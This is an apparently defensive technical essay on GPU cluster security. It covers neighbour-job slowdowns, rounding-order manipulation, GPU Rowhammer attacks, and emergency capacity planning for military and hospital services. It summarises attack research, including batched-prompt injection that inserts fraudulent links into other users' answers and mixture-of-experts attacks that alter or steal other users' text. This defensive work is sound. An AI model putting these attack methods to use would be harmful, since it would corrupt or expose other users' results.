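Quotas and fair queueing protect a model server's users from one another, but not from other jobs on the same machine. A neighbouring job can slow the server without sending it any requests, by competing for memory or for the links between processors. On some GPUs, a neighbour can also change the data a model uses and make its answers wrong. The cluster scheduler determines which jobs could interfere this way when it assigns each job to a machine.

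### What neighbours share

Jobs on different machines usually share network switches and storage. Jobs on the same machine also share its main memory, its operating system and the links between its processors. Jobs on the same GPU share that GPU's memory and computing units as well.

The operating system normally stops one job from reading or changing another's data, but it does little to limit how heavily a job uses its own memory. A program can read and rewrite its own memory at full speed without breaking any rule, and this delays other programs' memory requests. The accounting records show only that the job stayed within its allotment.

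### How a hostile job gets beside its target

Research has shown for years that public cloud customers can influence which machines run their work. In 2009, Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues rented virtual machines on Amazon's cloud and found that a few dollars bought a 40% chance of sharing a physical machine with a chosen customer. Venkatanathan Varadarajan and colleagues ran similar tests in 2015 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Several older methods no longer worked, but the researchers still ended up on the same machine as their targets about ten times as often as they would have under a placement policy designed for security. In 2022, Chongzhou Fang and colleagues studied schedulers that let users specify hardware requirements. A tenant who requests the same features as the target limits the scheduler to the few machines that suit both.

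These studies covered general cloud computing, and a GPU cluster is usually much smaller. Suppose a cluster has 64 machines with eight GPUs each. A training run uses four GPUs on each of 16 machines, and every machine has a GPU free. If a hostile tenant submits eight one-GPU jobs and the scheduler puts them on eight different machines at random, the chance that at least one shares a machine with the training run is about 91%. For a target on a single machine, the chance is 12.5%. Large runs are also easier to disrupt, because their parts usually synchronise after every step and one slow machine delays the rest.

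Packing small jobs onto partly used machines reduces fragmentation, but it also makes placement more predictable. If a sensitive job holds six GPUs on the only partly used machine, the next two-GPU job will go beside it. Operators who pack jobs therefore need to decide which tenants may share a machine.

Many clusters also give tenants more information about job placement, and more control over it, than they need. By default, Slurm shows every user which machines other people's jobs are running on, but an administrator can hide this. In Kubernetes, a tenant can name a machine directly in a pod's specification, which bypasses the scheduler. Administrators often mark machines with a "taint" to keep ordinary pods away, but a tenant can usually add the matching exception to their own pod. An admission rule should reject pods that use either method unless the tenant has permission to use those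 machines.

### What a neighbour did to AI jobs at Chalmers

Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson (2026) measured the damage a program can do to others on the same machine in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Congesting Distributed AI Within the Host Network*. They ran AI jobs beside hostile programs on two clusters, Vera and Minerva. The machines in both clusters had two 32-core Intel processors. Each Vera machine had four NVIDIA A40 GPUs, while each Minerva machine had eight L4 GPUs, newer memory and faster links between the processors.

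The hostile programs ran without special privileges, used up to 16 of the 64 cores, and never accessed the other job's data. One flooded main memory with reads and writes, and the other sent similar traffic across the link between the two processors. The table shows how long the same work took when the attack had its strongest effect, as a multiple of the time without an attack. The transformer figures are converted from the reported loss of speed.

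| Job under attack | Cluster | Memory attack | Inter-processor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with its data in main memory | Vera | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Transformer with its data in main memory | Minerva | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Transformer with its data in GPU memory | Vera | No effect | 1.5 |
| Transformer with its data in GPU memory | Minerva | No effect | 1.1 |
| Graph network trained on a GPU | Vera | 3.3 | Not reported |
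| Graph network trained on a GPU | Minerva | 1.35 | Not reported |
| Graph network trained on processors | Vera | 2.8 | Not reported |

The graph network, a model that learns from connections between items, slowed the most because it repeatedly fetched small pieces of a large graph from main memory. It took 3.3 times as long according to the thesis's discussion, and about 3.2 times according to its summary table. At 3.3 times, a ten-hour job would take 33 hours. If its owner had declared a 24-hour limit, the scheduler would stop it before it finished, so slowing a job can also destroy its work.

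The memory attack made reads from main memory take 7.6 times as long on Vera, but it did not slow down the transformer that kept its data in GPU memory. The transformer's GPUs exchanged results directly with one another, but some of those exchanges had to cross the link between the processors. The second attack, on that link, cut the transformer's speed by a third.

The slowdown comes from the way the parts of a machine pass requests to each other. Each path has a fixed number of credits. A request uses one credit until the receiving part acknowledges it, so the most data a path can carry is:

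highest throughput = credits × 64 bytes ÷ time per request

With 100 credits and 80 nanoseconds per request (both invented figures), the path can carry 80 gigabytes per second. If a neighbour's traffic doubles the time per request, the limit falls to 40 gigabytes per second. Earlier research that the thesis builds on found that ordinary programs accidentally slowed some of their neighbours by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, so a slowdown of that size is weak evidence of an attack.

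On Vera, four GPUs share 64 cores, so a tenant who requests one GPU and a proportionate share of the cores gets 16, as many as the strongest attack used. The inter-processor attack needed only four cores to reach its full effect on the transformer that kept its data in GPU memory. Both successful attacks ran only on CPUs, so a GPU quota does not limit them, and a fair-share rule that counts only GPU use would not register them. An operator who lets CPU-only jobs fill the spare cores of GPU machines should keep those jobs off machines that run other tenants' sensitive work.

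### The attacks that failed

Four other attacks did no measurable harm. One tried to congest the connections between a processor's cores, which probably had too much capacity for it to fill. Another tried to copy data onto the victim's GPU, but the cluster's GPUs were set to accept only one process at a time. A third sent traffic between two attacking GPUs on different processors to crowd the path to a third GPU. The link between the processors was slower than the connections to the GPUs, so the attack couldn't send enough traffic to slow the victim.

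The fourth attack copied data back and forth between a GPU and main memory. Vera's monitoring software, which its administrators had installed to prevent waste, terminated most of these runs early because they used their GPUs inefficiently. This check would be less useful against the successful attacks, which need no GPU.

Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson ran attacker and victim inside one Slurm job so that both programs would start at the same moment, which bypassed any limits that the clusters apply to separate jobs. The experiment therefore does not show how easily an attacker could get a job onto the same machine as a target. Ordinary limits on cores and memory size probably would not have helped much, since they do not restrict how fast a job uses its memory. Some Intel processors can cap each tenant's memory bandwidth, which they propose as a defence but did not test. They also did not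 test AMD processors or GPUs with fast direct links to each other. Such GPUs should rely less on the link between processors.

### Background load can change the order of a sum

Delay can lead to wrong answers through stale models and skipped checks, but another job on the same GPU can affect a calculation more directly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and get 100 again. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and the total would round to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they often split a sum among many threads that add their parts in whatever order they finish.

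In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could exploit this through other work on the GPU. Their simplest classifier added 1,000 products and compared the total with a threshold. They chose inputs that lay exactly on the threshold, then searched for a background workload that would push the answer one way. With that workload running, the classifier gave the answer they wanted at least 82.7% of the time.

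In double precision, the most precise format tested, no order of addition could change the answer once the input was 2.4 billionths away from the threshold. The margin is wider in the less precise formats that most AI models use, but an input far enough from the threshold is still safe.

They also tested a graph network that sorted 500 items into categories. It got an average of 405 right on ordinary inputs, and 403 with the hostile workload running. The effect was larger on inputs that the researchers had already altered to confuse the model, where they report a drop in accuracy of up to 4.6%. In their table, the average for that case falls from 316 correct answers to 303, but results varied by more than that between the 100 trained models. Two of the researchers work at Groq, which sells chips that compete with GPUs, though the rounding effect is well established.

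An attacker would need to share the GPU and test many workloads against the same input. The search allowed up to 100,000 trial runs for each input, so an attacker who cannot see the model's answers, or who gets only one attempt at each input, has little chance of success. An ordinary job on the same GPU could still accidentally change the model's answer when the decision is very close.

The remedy is to avoid acting automatically on near-ties. For example, the operator of a military classifier that separates civilian from military vehicles can run sample inputs many times under varied background loads, record how far the scores move, and send any case within several times that distance of a tie to a person. Some software also has fixed-order versions of these calculations, but they can be slower, and the researchers warn that replacing every affected operation in a graph network would take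 substantial work. GPU partitioning is no substitute, since the order of addition changed with the partition layout. Limiting the GPU's power made no notable difference.

### Neighbours that flip bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program reads one row of cells rapidly enough, charge can leak from the next row until a bit changes. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer. The program doesn't need permission to write to the next row, but it must run on the GPU, and clusters are built to let users run their own code there.

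*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. Single flips damaged five image-recognition models, and one cut ResNet50's accuracy from about 80% to less than 0.1%.

One bit can do this because the half-precision format stores each of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a fraction and an exponent. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and far outweighs the other numbers in the calculation. Two other flips changed the fraction and had almost no effect. The researchers found no harmful flip for models stored in the larger 32-bit format, although they thought a longer search would probably find one.

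The attack needed the attacker and victim to take turns using a GPU, with their data close together in its memory and error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on an RTX 3080. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in January 2025. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA advised enabling system-level ECC on a long list of workstation and data-centre GPUs.

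Three attacks published in 2026 went beyond damaging a model. The first two, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used bit flips in GPU memory to take control of the whole computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* notes that they work only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default on many machines. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that gains administrator rights on an A6000. It works with the IOMMU enabled, and on a machine with only one tenant. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs researchers tested were vulnerable.

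ECC stopped all of these attacks until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to cause far more bit flips. With ECC off, four workstation GPUs had between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 work. When so many bits flip, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. ECC can detect two flips in a block but not repair them, and three can cause it to make a wrong repair without warning.

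On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each error stopped everything on the GPU until someone reset it. Recovery can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, so a GPU that crashed after every hour of work could be unavailable a quarter of the time. If nine unrepairable errors occur in one section of the memory, the GPU marks itself as defective, so a persistent attacker could make the operator lose the card. The researchers also gained administrator rights with ECC on.

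| Attack | Conditions | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 shared in turns, ECC off | Ruined image models |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | GDDR6 GPU, ECC and IOMMU off | Control of the computer |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A6000, ECC off; IOMMU may be on | Administrator rights |
| GPUThor (2026) | A6000, ECC on | GPU crashes and administrator rights |

Administrator rights on a single machine can expose the whole queue. On a Slurm cluster that uses MUNGE, an attacker who started with an ordinary job can use those rights to read the shared key and act as any user. Operators should therefore treat vulnerable GPUs as a threat to the scheduler as well as to other jobs on the same machine.

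Lin and colleagues' attack caused no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in most large training clusters, or on newer GDDR6 models. Their results are therefore most relevant to universities and smaller cloud services that use workstation cards. The GPUs that showed no flips may still be vulnerable, since the same group went from causing eight flips on the A6000 to causing many thousands within about a year.

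The researchers told NVIDIA about the new attack in April 2026. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates NVIDIA's security notice to 21 August and the planned release of the exploit code to 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, passed NVIDIA's guidance on to its members. NVIDIA recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, and data-centre GPUs where operators need more assurance. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how tenants share GPUs. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips.

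The IOMMU protects less than the notice might suggest. It blocked the version of the new attack that relied on detected errors, but not the version that used a silent triple flip. Tests with ECC off found only two triple flips, compared with 387 double flips, so turning on the IOMMU removes most of the attacker's opportunities but not all.

### Requests that change other users' answers

The KV-cache attacks on a model server delay other users' requests. In some designs, a request can also change another user's answer. One such design is the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small networks, called experts. Some versions limit how many tokens each expert can process from a batch, to spread the work evenly.

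*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains the weakness with a small example. Two requests have two tokens each, and each of two experts can take two tokens. If all four tokens suit the first expert best, the request that the server handles first fills that expert. The server then sends the other request's tokens to the second expert or drops them, which makes that request's answer worse. A hostile user can write requests that fill the experts another user's request needs.

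This attack assumes that the model limits how many tokens each expert processes across the whole batch, and that the attacker supplies every request in the batch except the victim's. The second condition is hard to meet on a busy service, where strangers' requests mix, but it is more realistic at a quiet hour, when one customer may account for most of the traffic. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) used a similar dependence between requests in a batch to recover another user's text instead of altering an answer. Its attack needed full knowledge of the model, control over the order of requests in the batch, and repeated attempts in batches with the same victim. Neither paper is evidence of an attack on a commercial service.

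An operator can remove the dependence by choosing a model server that never drops or redirects tokens because of other requests. If that is too slow, the server can batch each customer's requests separately, though small batches use the GPU less efficiently. To test a server, the operator can set it to its most predictable settings and send the same question alone, then among ordinary requests, and then among requests from a single test account that closely resemble the question. Rounding normally causes small differences, but the answers should differ no more in the third case than in the second.

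A simpler version of the problem needs no special model. To save money, some applications join several questions into one prompt. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) studies what happens when one of those questions is malicious. Because the model reads all the questions together, an attacker can change the other answers, or add material such as a link to a fraudulent website, just by submitting a question. Applications should never join questions from different customers in one prompt. Continuous batching does not do this, since it keeps each request's text separate.

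### What each form of separation costs

Whole-machine allocation gives a machine to one tenant at a time, which protects the tenant from all the memory and processor-link attacks at Chalmers. The number of machines needed depends heavily on whether the rule applies to each job or to each tenant. Suppose ten tenants each have 12 one-GPU jobs to run on machines with eight GPUs. If all tenants may share machines, the jobs fit on 15. If each tenant fills its own machines, the jobs need 20, and a quarter of the GPUs sit idle. If every job gets its own machine, they need 120.

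For jobs that use all eight GPUs, like most of the requests in Alibaba's 2024 records, whole-machine allocation leaves no GPUs unused. Even so, tenants still share the network and storage, and a tenant can leave something behind for the next one. For example, an attacker who gained administrator rights could alter the machine's software, so a sensitive job should start on a machine that the operator has reset and reinstalled. If that takes 15 minutes, it adds 2.5% to a ten-hour job but doubles the time for a 15-minute one.

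NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and computing units. Lin and colleagues argue that MIG would block attacks like their 2025 one because it keeps different tenants' data in separate parts of the memory, but they did not test this. MIG does not separate main memory or the links between processors. The A6000, the card with the best-documented weakness, does not support MIG.

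MIG can improve utilisation when jobs are small, since up to seven can share a GPU that a single job would otherwise occupy. But the partitions come in fixed sizes. On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, the smallest has 10 GB, so a model that needs 12 GB has to take a 20 GB partition and leave 8 GB unused.

ECC protects only the contents of memory, within the limits described above. It does not separate tenants or stop them from slowing each other's jobs. On the A6000 it takes about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. These losses are small compared with the benefit of protection against accidental errors and most known attacks, so an operator should turn ECC on wherever the hardware supports it.

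Trust-based placement groups let tenants share machines only with others in the same group. If the ten tenants above form two groups of five, each group needs eight machines, or 16 in total, one more than with unrestricted sharing. Groups are the most useful of these measures for many clusters because they require so few extra machines. They protect tenants only if the other members can be trusted, and an attacker who steals a member's account can share machines with the rest of the group.

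Separate clusters can also have their own schedulers, keys, networks and administrators, so taking over one does not give an attacker control of the other's queue. However, jobs waiting in one cluster cannot use idle machines in the other. In the queueing model from earlier, splitting ten machines at 90% utilisation into two clusters of five raises the average wait for one-machine jobs from about 0.7 job lengths to 1.5. To bring the wait back to 0.7, the operator would have to run both clusters at about 82% utilisation.

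| Defence | Separates | Leaves exposed | Cost in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine for each tenant | Main memory, processor links and GPUs | Network, storage and whatever the last tenant left behind | 20 machines instead of 15 |
| MIG | Memory and computing units within a GPU | Main memory and processor links | Unused memory in fixed-size partitions |
| ECC | Nothing, but repairs single flips | Slowdowns and multiple flips | 6.5% of memory and 3% to 10% of speed on an A6000 |
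| Trust-based groups | Members from outsiders | Members to each other | 16 machines instead of 15 |
| Separate clusters | Hardware, schedulers and keys | Any shared accounts, staff or storage | 82% utilisation instead of 90% for the same wait |

### A rule for choosing

Two jobs may share a component only if the operator could accept either job's owner slowing or corrupting the other's work through it. The operator can apply this rule to the GPU, the machine and the cluster in turn.

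Jobs should take turns on one GPU only if they belong to the same project, because taking turns offers the least protection of any way to share a GPU. Teams in the same trust group can share a GPU through MIG. Otherwise, each job should have whole GPUs. Trust groups should consist of people the organisation has identified and can hold to account, and unverified accounts should have their own group. On machines with GDDR6 cards, it is safer to assume that any tenant who can run code might gain administrator rights, and to keep those machines out of clusters that handle sensitive work.

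A job needs its own machine if a slowdown would make it miss an important deadline. The fraud detector's update takes three hours and is due eight hours after submission. If a neighbour slowed it as much as the graph network was slowed on Vera, it would take 9.9 hours and miss its deadline even if it started immediately. A student's tuning runs can share a machine with classmates' jobs, since losing an evening does little harm.

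A separate cluster is worth its cost if an intruder who controls one machine must not be able to reach the other work. This applies to classified military systems and to services whose failure could kill people, if the rest of the cluster is open to outside users. If a company's tenants are all its own employees, trust groups and whole machines for critical jobs will usually be enough.

Placement rules often fail in unusual cases, such as when a job restarts after preemption or is submitted for a particular machine. The operator can submit both kinds of job from test accounts in different groups and check which machines they run on. Accounting records list the machines each job used and when, so a search of the past month can find every time jobs from different groups overlapped on one machine. The operator should also check that ECC and the IOMMU are on for each machine, and repeat the check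 after firmware updates, which can restore the default settings.

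## Keep essential military and civilian services running

Placement rules keep hostile jobs off the machines that an essential service uses, but the service still needs enough machines when demand surges, a supplier fails or someone floods the queue with jobs. Armed forces, hospitals and public researchers often rent or share machines, so keeping their services running depends partly on contracts and law.

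### Who depends on computing they do not own

The clearest public evidence of dependence on commercial AI suppliers concerns the US military. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, reports that the Department of Defense announced agreements with seven companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to run their AI systems on its classified networks. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that US national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. Neither source measures how much hardware the military shares with other customers, and there appears to be no public figure.

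Public research programmes share computing by design. Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on national supercomputers, and France does the same with its Jean Zay supercomputer. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends that technology companies supply more computing to researchers through a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource.

Official documents give more information about the duties of hospitals and emergency services than about their use of shared AI computing. The US HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to plan for restoring patient data and protecting it while they work in emergency mode. Since 2013, the British government has told central departments to consider cloud services before other options, and it strongly recommends the same to other public bodies. Neither policy shows how many clinical AI tools would stop if a cloud provider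 ran short of GPUs. A hospital can find out which of its own tools are at risk by listing its AI suppliers and asking each one where the model runs, who else uses those GPUs and what happens when they are full.

### Emergency priority in the United States

The Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends that the Department of Defense make agreements with cloud providers and other operators for priority access to computing in a national emergency. The recommendation does not by itself give the military priority.

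The nearest public follow-up is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. It orders officials to write a roadmap within 90 days for giving national security agencies adequate access to advanced computing. It also tells agencies to speed up the adoption of models from several vendors, and to use contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the forces rely on. The public text has no clause on emergency priority, but the memorandum also orders a classified annex, which could contain one. The roadmap was due around September, but no public version appears to have been released.

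The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put certain contracts first, which might give the military priority without a new agreement. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) notes that the government has also used the law in civilian emergencies, for example to speed up supplies and electrical repairs in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. The Commerce Department applies the law to industry through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS). Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules, orders rated DX go ahead of those rated DO, which go ahead of unrated orders. Orders with the same rating have equal priority, so the ratings cannot settle a conflict between two DX customers.

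It is unclear whether DPAS covers cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)* describes the Commerce Department's authority as covering "industrial resources". The bureau's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) added a definition of "services", but its explanation of changes does not mention cloud computing. Executive Order 13603 also gives the department authority over materials, services and facilities that no other department controls, and rented GPU time could plausibly count as a service under that wording. There appears to be no public example of a rating on a cloud contract, so an operator should get legal advice before relying on such a rating.

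Even a valid rating would only rank contracts, so the provider would still have to turn it into a reservation or a priority in its own scheduler. Suppliers normally have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, with much shorter limits for some emergency orders. A rating could therefore help secure capacity for a long crisis, but it could not restore a service within minutes. Small purchases might not carry a rating, because US firms are not required to put one on orders below $125,000. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, renting 12 GPUs for a month would cost about $26,000, well below that threshold.

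The law also lapses from time to time. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new rated contracts during a lapse in autumn 2025, although they could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones. Congress later extended the act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Another report from the Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, describes a bill that would add five years and set conditions on using the priority power. Anyone whose emergency plan relies on a rating should check that the power is in force.

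The government has recently turned to the act for other problems. In February 2026, in a dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon threatened to use it to gain unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. In June, according to *Michael Cadenazzi* (Edwards, 2026), the president invoked it so that munitions makers could coordinate with the Pentagon through voluntary agreements. Cloud providers could presumably make similar agreements about computing.

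### Europe and Britain

The European Union has a more direct rule for its public supercomputers. Council Regulation 2021/1173 covers the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys and runs these machines with member states. At the Union's request, its executive director must grant direct access to work that the Union considers essential for emergency services, crisis management, or security and defence. The rule covers only EuroHPC machines, so it does not help a hospital that rents GPUs from a commercial cloud. The EU's Chips Act also allows priority orders in a crisis, but these are for semiconductors, and chips delivered months later would not shorten the current queue.

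Britain does not appear to have a standing scheme that ranks contracts as DPAS does. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations to requisition property, which might include computers, but those regulations lapse after 30 days. A service in Britain or continental Europe that relies on commercial GPUs should therefore assume that its contract determines its place in the queue.

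### Six ways to secure capacity

A service can buy its own machines, reserve shared ones, reclaim shared ones when it needs them, or prepare a substitute. The recovery times in the table are judgements, and each operator should replace them with measurements.

| Arrangement | Cost | Recovery time | Attacks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machines | Highest, since they are idle outside peaks | No queue; hours or days if the site fails | Flooding the service itself, or taking over its administrators' accounts |
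| Reservation on shared machines | Payment for idle hours | No queue once it starts | Deleting or shrinking the reservation |
| Guaranteed quota that others can borrow | Lower, since borrowers use idle GPUs | Minutes, to stop the borrower's job and load the model | Changing the quota, or scattering jobs so that free GPUs are on the wrong machines |
| Right to preempt | Little for the service, but other tenants lose work | Minutes | Stealing the right |
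| Second provider | Second contract, data copies and regular tests | Minutes if a copy is running; days if not | Stealing a login that works at both providers |
| Small model on local hardware | One or a few GPUs, and weaker answers | Seconds to minutes | Causing an outage to force the switch |

Operators have to reserve machines before an emergency. If an operator creates a reservation at noon on a full cluster where jobs can run for 24 hours, some machines may not be free until noon the next day. The operator can stop the running jobs, but only with the right to preempt them. Long-term cloud reservations avoid the wait but are expensive. The Action Plan notes that companies often have to sign long-term contracts for large amounts of computing, which most academics and many startups can't afford.

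A service that people's lives depend on can sensibly combine a reservation for its expected peak with a local fallback for when the whole cluster or its network fails. Preemption is better kept for demand beyond the forecast. A service that preempts other jobs every day is short of capacity, and other tenants lose work as a result.

### How many GPUs to reserve

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a model to flag brain scans that may show a stroke, so that a radiologist reads those first. In this invented example, 120 scans arrive per hour at the busiest time, and each occupies one GPU for an average of three minutes. The hospitals want the model to start processing every scan within two minutes of its arrival.

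The scans need 120 × 3 ÷ 60 = 6 GPUs running constantly. With only six, the queue would keep growing because there would be no spare capacity to clear it. If scans arrive at random, no number of GPUs can guarantee the two-minute limit, so the hospitals must accept some misses, and they choose to allow them for 1% of scans at the busiest time.

The calculation uses a formula that Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. Let a be the load in GPUs, here 6, and c the number of GPUs reserved. An operator can work out an intermediate number, B, in a spreadsheet by starting from B = 1 and updating it once for each GPU, with n running from 1 to c:

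new B = a × old B ÷ (n + a × old B)

The chance that a scan finds every GPU busy is then:

C = B ÷ (1 − (a ÷ c) × (1 − B))

The chance that it waits longer than a time t is:

C × e^(−(c − a) × t ÷ mean scan time)

With ten GPUs, B is 0.043 and C is 0.101. The last factor is e^(−4 × 2 ÷ 3), or 0.069, so about 0.7% of scans wait longer than two minutes. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of GPUs and for a peak 25% above the forecast.

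| GPUs reserved | Wait over 2 minutes at 120 scans per hour | Wait over 2 minutes at 150 scans per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32% | Queue grows without limit |
| 8 | 9.4% | 58% |
| 9 | 2.7% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 12 | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |

Ten GPUs meet the target if nothing goes wrong. If each machine has two GPUs, the hospitals should reserve six machines, or 12 GPUs, so that ten remain when one machine fails. The spare machine also covers a peak 25% above the forecast, but only if no machine has failed. An intruder with a hospital login could use up that margin by submitting 30 extra scans an hour, so the service needs a limit on what each hospital can send.

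Assuming that scans arrive at random is also optimistic for an emergency service. After a serious road accident, 20 scans might arrive together. Twelve could start at once, but if each took three minutes, the other eight would wait three minutes. Starting all 20 within the limit would take 20 GPUs. The hospitals could instead let a doctor mark the most urgent scans to go first, without adding hardware.

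### Lend idle GPUs without losing them

At night, the same hospitals might send 30 scans an hour, a load of 1.5 GPUs. Five GPUs would meet the target. With three machines kept for the work and one as a spare, other tenants could borrow the remaining two machines, or four GPUs.

How many GPUs the operator should lend depends on how quickly it can get them back. If stopping a borrower's job and loading the scan model together take five minutes, a reclaimed GPU can't help with a scan that must start within two minutes. The operator should reclaim the machines before the morning rush, and should not lend the ones that the service needs to handle a sudden burst.

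*DeepShare*, the September 2026 paper that profiled a university cluster, proposes a scheduler for lending training capacity in this way. Tenants label each job "guaranteed" or "best-effort". Guaranteed jobs count against the tenant's quota, and the scheduler never preempts them. Best-effort jobs run on idle GPUs, up to twice the tenant's quota by default, and the scheduler can stop them when a guaranteed job needs the space. It decides whose jobs go first by calculating an assurance score for each tenant:

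assurance = GPUs the tenant's guaranteed jobs hold ÷ the smaller of its quota and its guaranteed demand

For example, a tenant with a quota of eight GPUs that needs four and holds two has a score of 0.5. The scheduler places guaranteed jobs from tenants with lower scores first. It averages each score over recent 50-millisecond scheduling cycles so that the score does not change suddenly when a job ends.

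The researchers replayed 23,859 jobs from Venus, a public trace recorded in 2020, and 3,200 jobs from their own cluster in a simulator. Venus has no tenant quotas, so they divided its users into 12 groups and set each group's quota from its past use. Average GPU utilisation was 70.6%, compared with 54.5% under the best existing scheduler they tested, and the average wait fell from 33 minutes to 18.

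The comparison on their own cluster's records is more relevant to an essential service. Simulated fixed quotas, with jobs run in order of arrival, gave every tenant its guaranteed GPUs, but jobs waited an average of 27 hours. DeepShare gave the same guarantee with an average wait of 19 minutes. This gap exaggerates how much lending would improve on the real cluster, where the average wait was 74 minutes, because the simulated quotas were far stricter than anything its users had experienced. However, the real cluster often failed to give tenants their quotas, and its average assurance score was only 0.75.

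In a test of 50 jobs on a real 16-GPU cluster, DeepShare also reportedly met its service target for guaranteed tenants 93% of the time. This figure is the share of cases, counted across tenants and scheduling cycles, in which a tenant's averaged score was at least 0.95, not the share of jobs that finished on time. A tenant with no guaranteed jobs waiting or running scores 1, so quiet tenants raise the figure. Most failures came during bursts of submissions and just after preemptions, when a service under attack would most need its GPUs.

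No tenant in the study was hostile. Under the scoring rule, a tenant gains nothing by claiming to need more than its quota, but it can gain by padding its demand up to the quota. In the example above, if the tenant submitted enough unnecessary guaranteed jobs to raise its demand from four GPUs to eight, its score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and its jobs would move ahead of those of an honest tenant with a score of 0.4. Such padding matters when guaranteed demand exceeds the cluster's capacity, as happened in about 8% of peak-hour cycles in the Venus simulation. An operator can avoid this by keeping total guaranteed quotas below the number of GPUs that would still work after a machine failed.

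DeepShare also lets a best-effort job run on the same GPU as a guaranteed one, and removes the best-effort job only after three consecutive measurements show too much slowdown. This sharing is unsuitable for an essential service if the other tenants are untrusted. Lending whole GPUs, without running two jobs on one GPU, still cut the average wait by 37% compared with fixed quotas in the 16-GPU test.

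### A second provider and a smaller local model

A service can lose its main supplier without any attack. Noury reports that in March 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that military contractors had to stop doing business with Anthropic immediately, and the company challenged the designation in court. Whichever side was right, a service that used only Anthropic's models could have needed a replacement at once.

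A second provider helps only if it has free GPUs when the first one fails. Other customers may switch at the same time, so the contract needs to reserve GPUs. The service should also send a steady share of its real work there, perhaps 5%, because an unused standby can have an expired login or an outdated model without anyone noticing. The two providers need separate credentials and administrators so that one stolen account can't cancel jobs at both.

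Switching to another provider's model can also change the answers. Before relying on a second model, the hospitals could run 500 past scans through both models and have a radiologist review the cases where the results differ. An attacker who knows the second model is weaker might cause an outage to force the switch, so the operator should investigate any unexplained change of provider as a possible attack.

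A smaller model on local hardware avoids dependence on an outside network. Memory is the main limit. A language model with 70 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each needs 140 gigabytes, and therefore several GPUs. One with 8 billion parameters stored in four bits each needs 4 gigabytes, so it fits on a single workstation card with room for the KV cache. The small model will usually be less accurate, and staff need a visible warning when it is in use. For some tasks, using no model may be safer. If the scan service fails, radiologists can read scans in order of arrival and take calls about suspected strokes, provided the hospital has enough radiologists on duty.

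### Who may invoke the emergency class

A saboteur who can displace other users' jobs can idle far more GPUs than they take. A training run stalls when it loses any of its parts, so one who used the hospitals' emergency class to take 12 GPUs on six machines could stop six 64-GPU runs and leave 384 GPUs doing no useful work. The operator should therefore cap the size of the emergency class and also limit which jobs it can displace, ideally to those whose owners accepted interruption in return for cheap or borrowed capacity.

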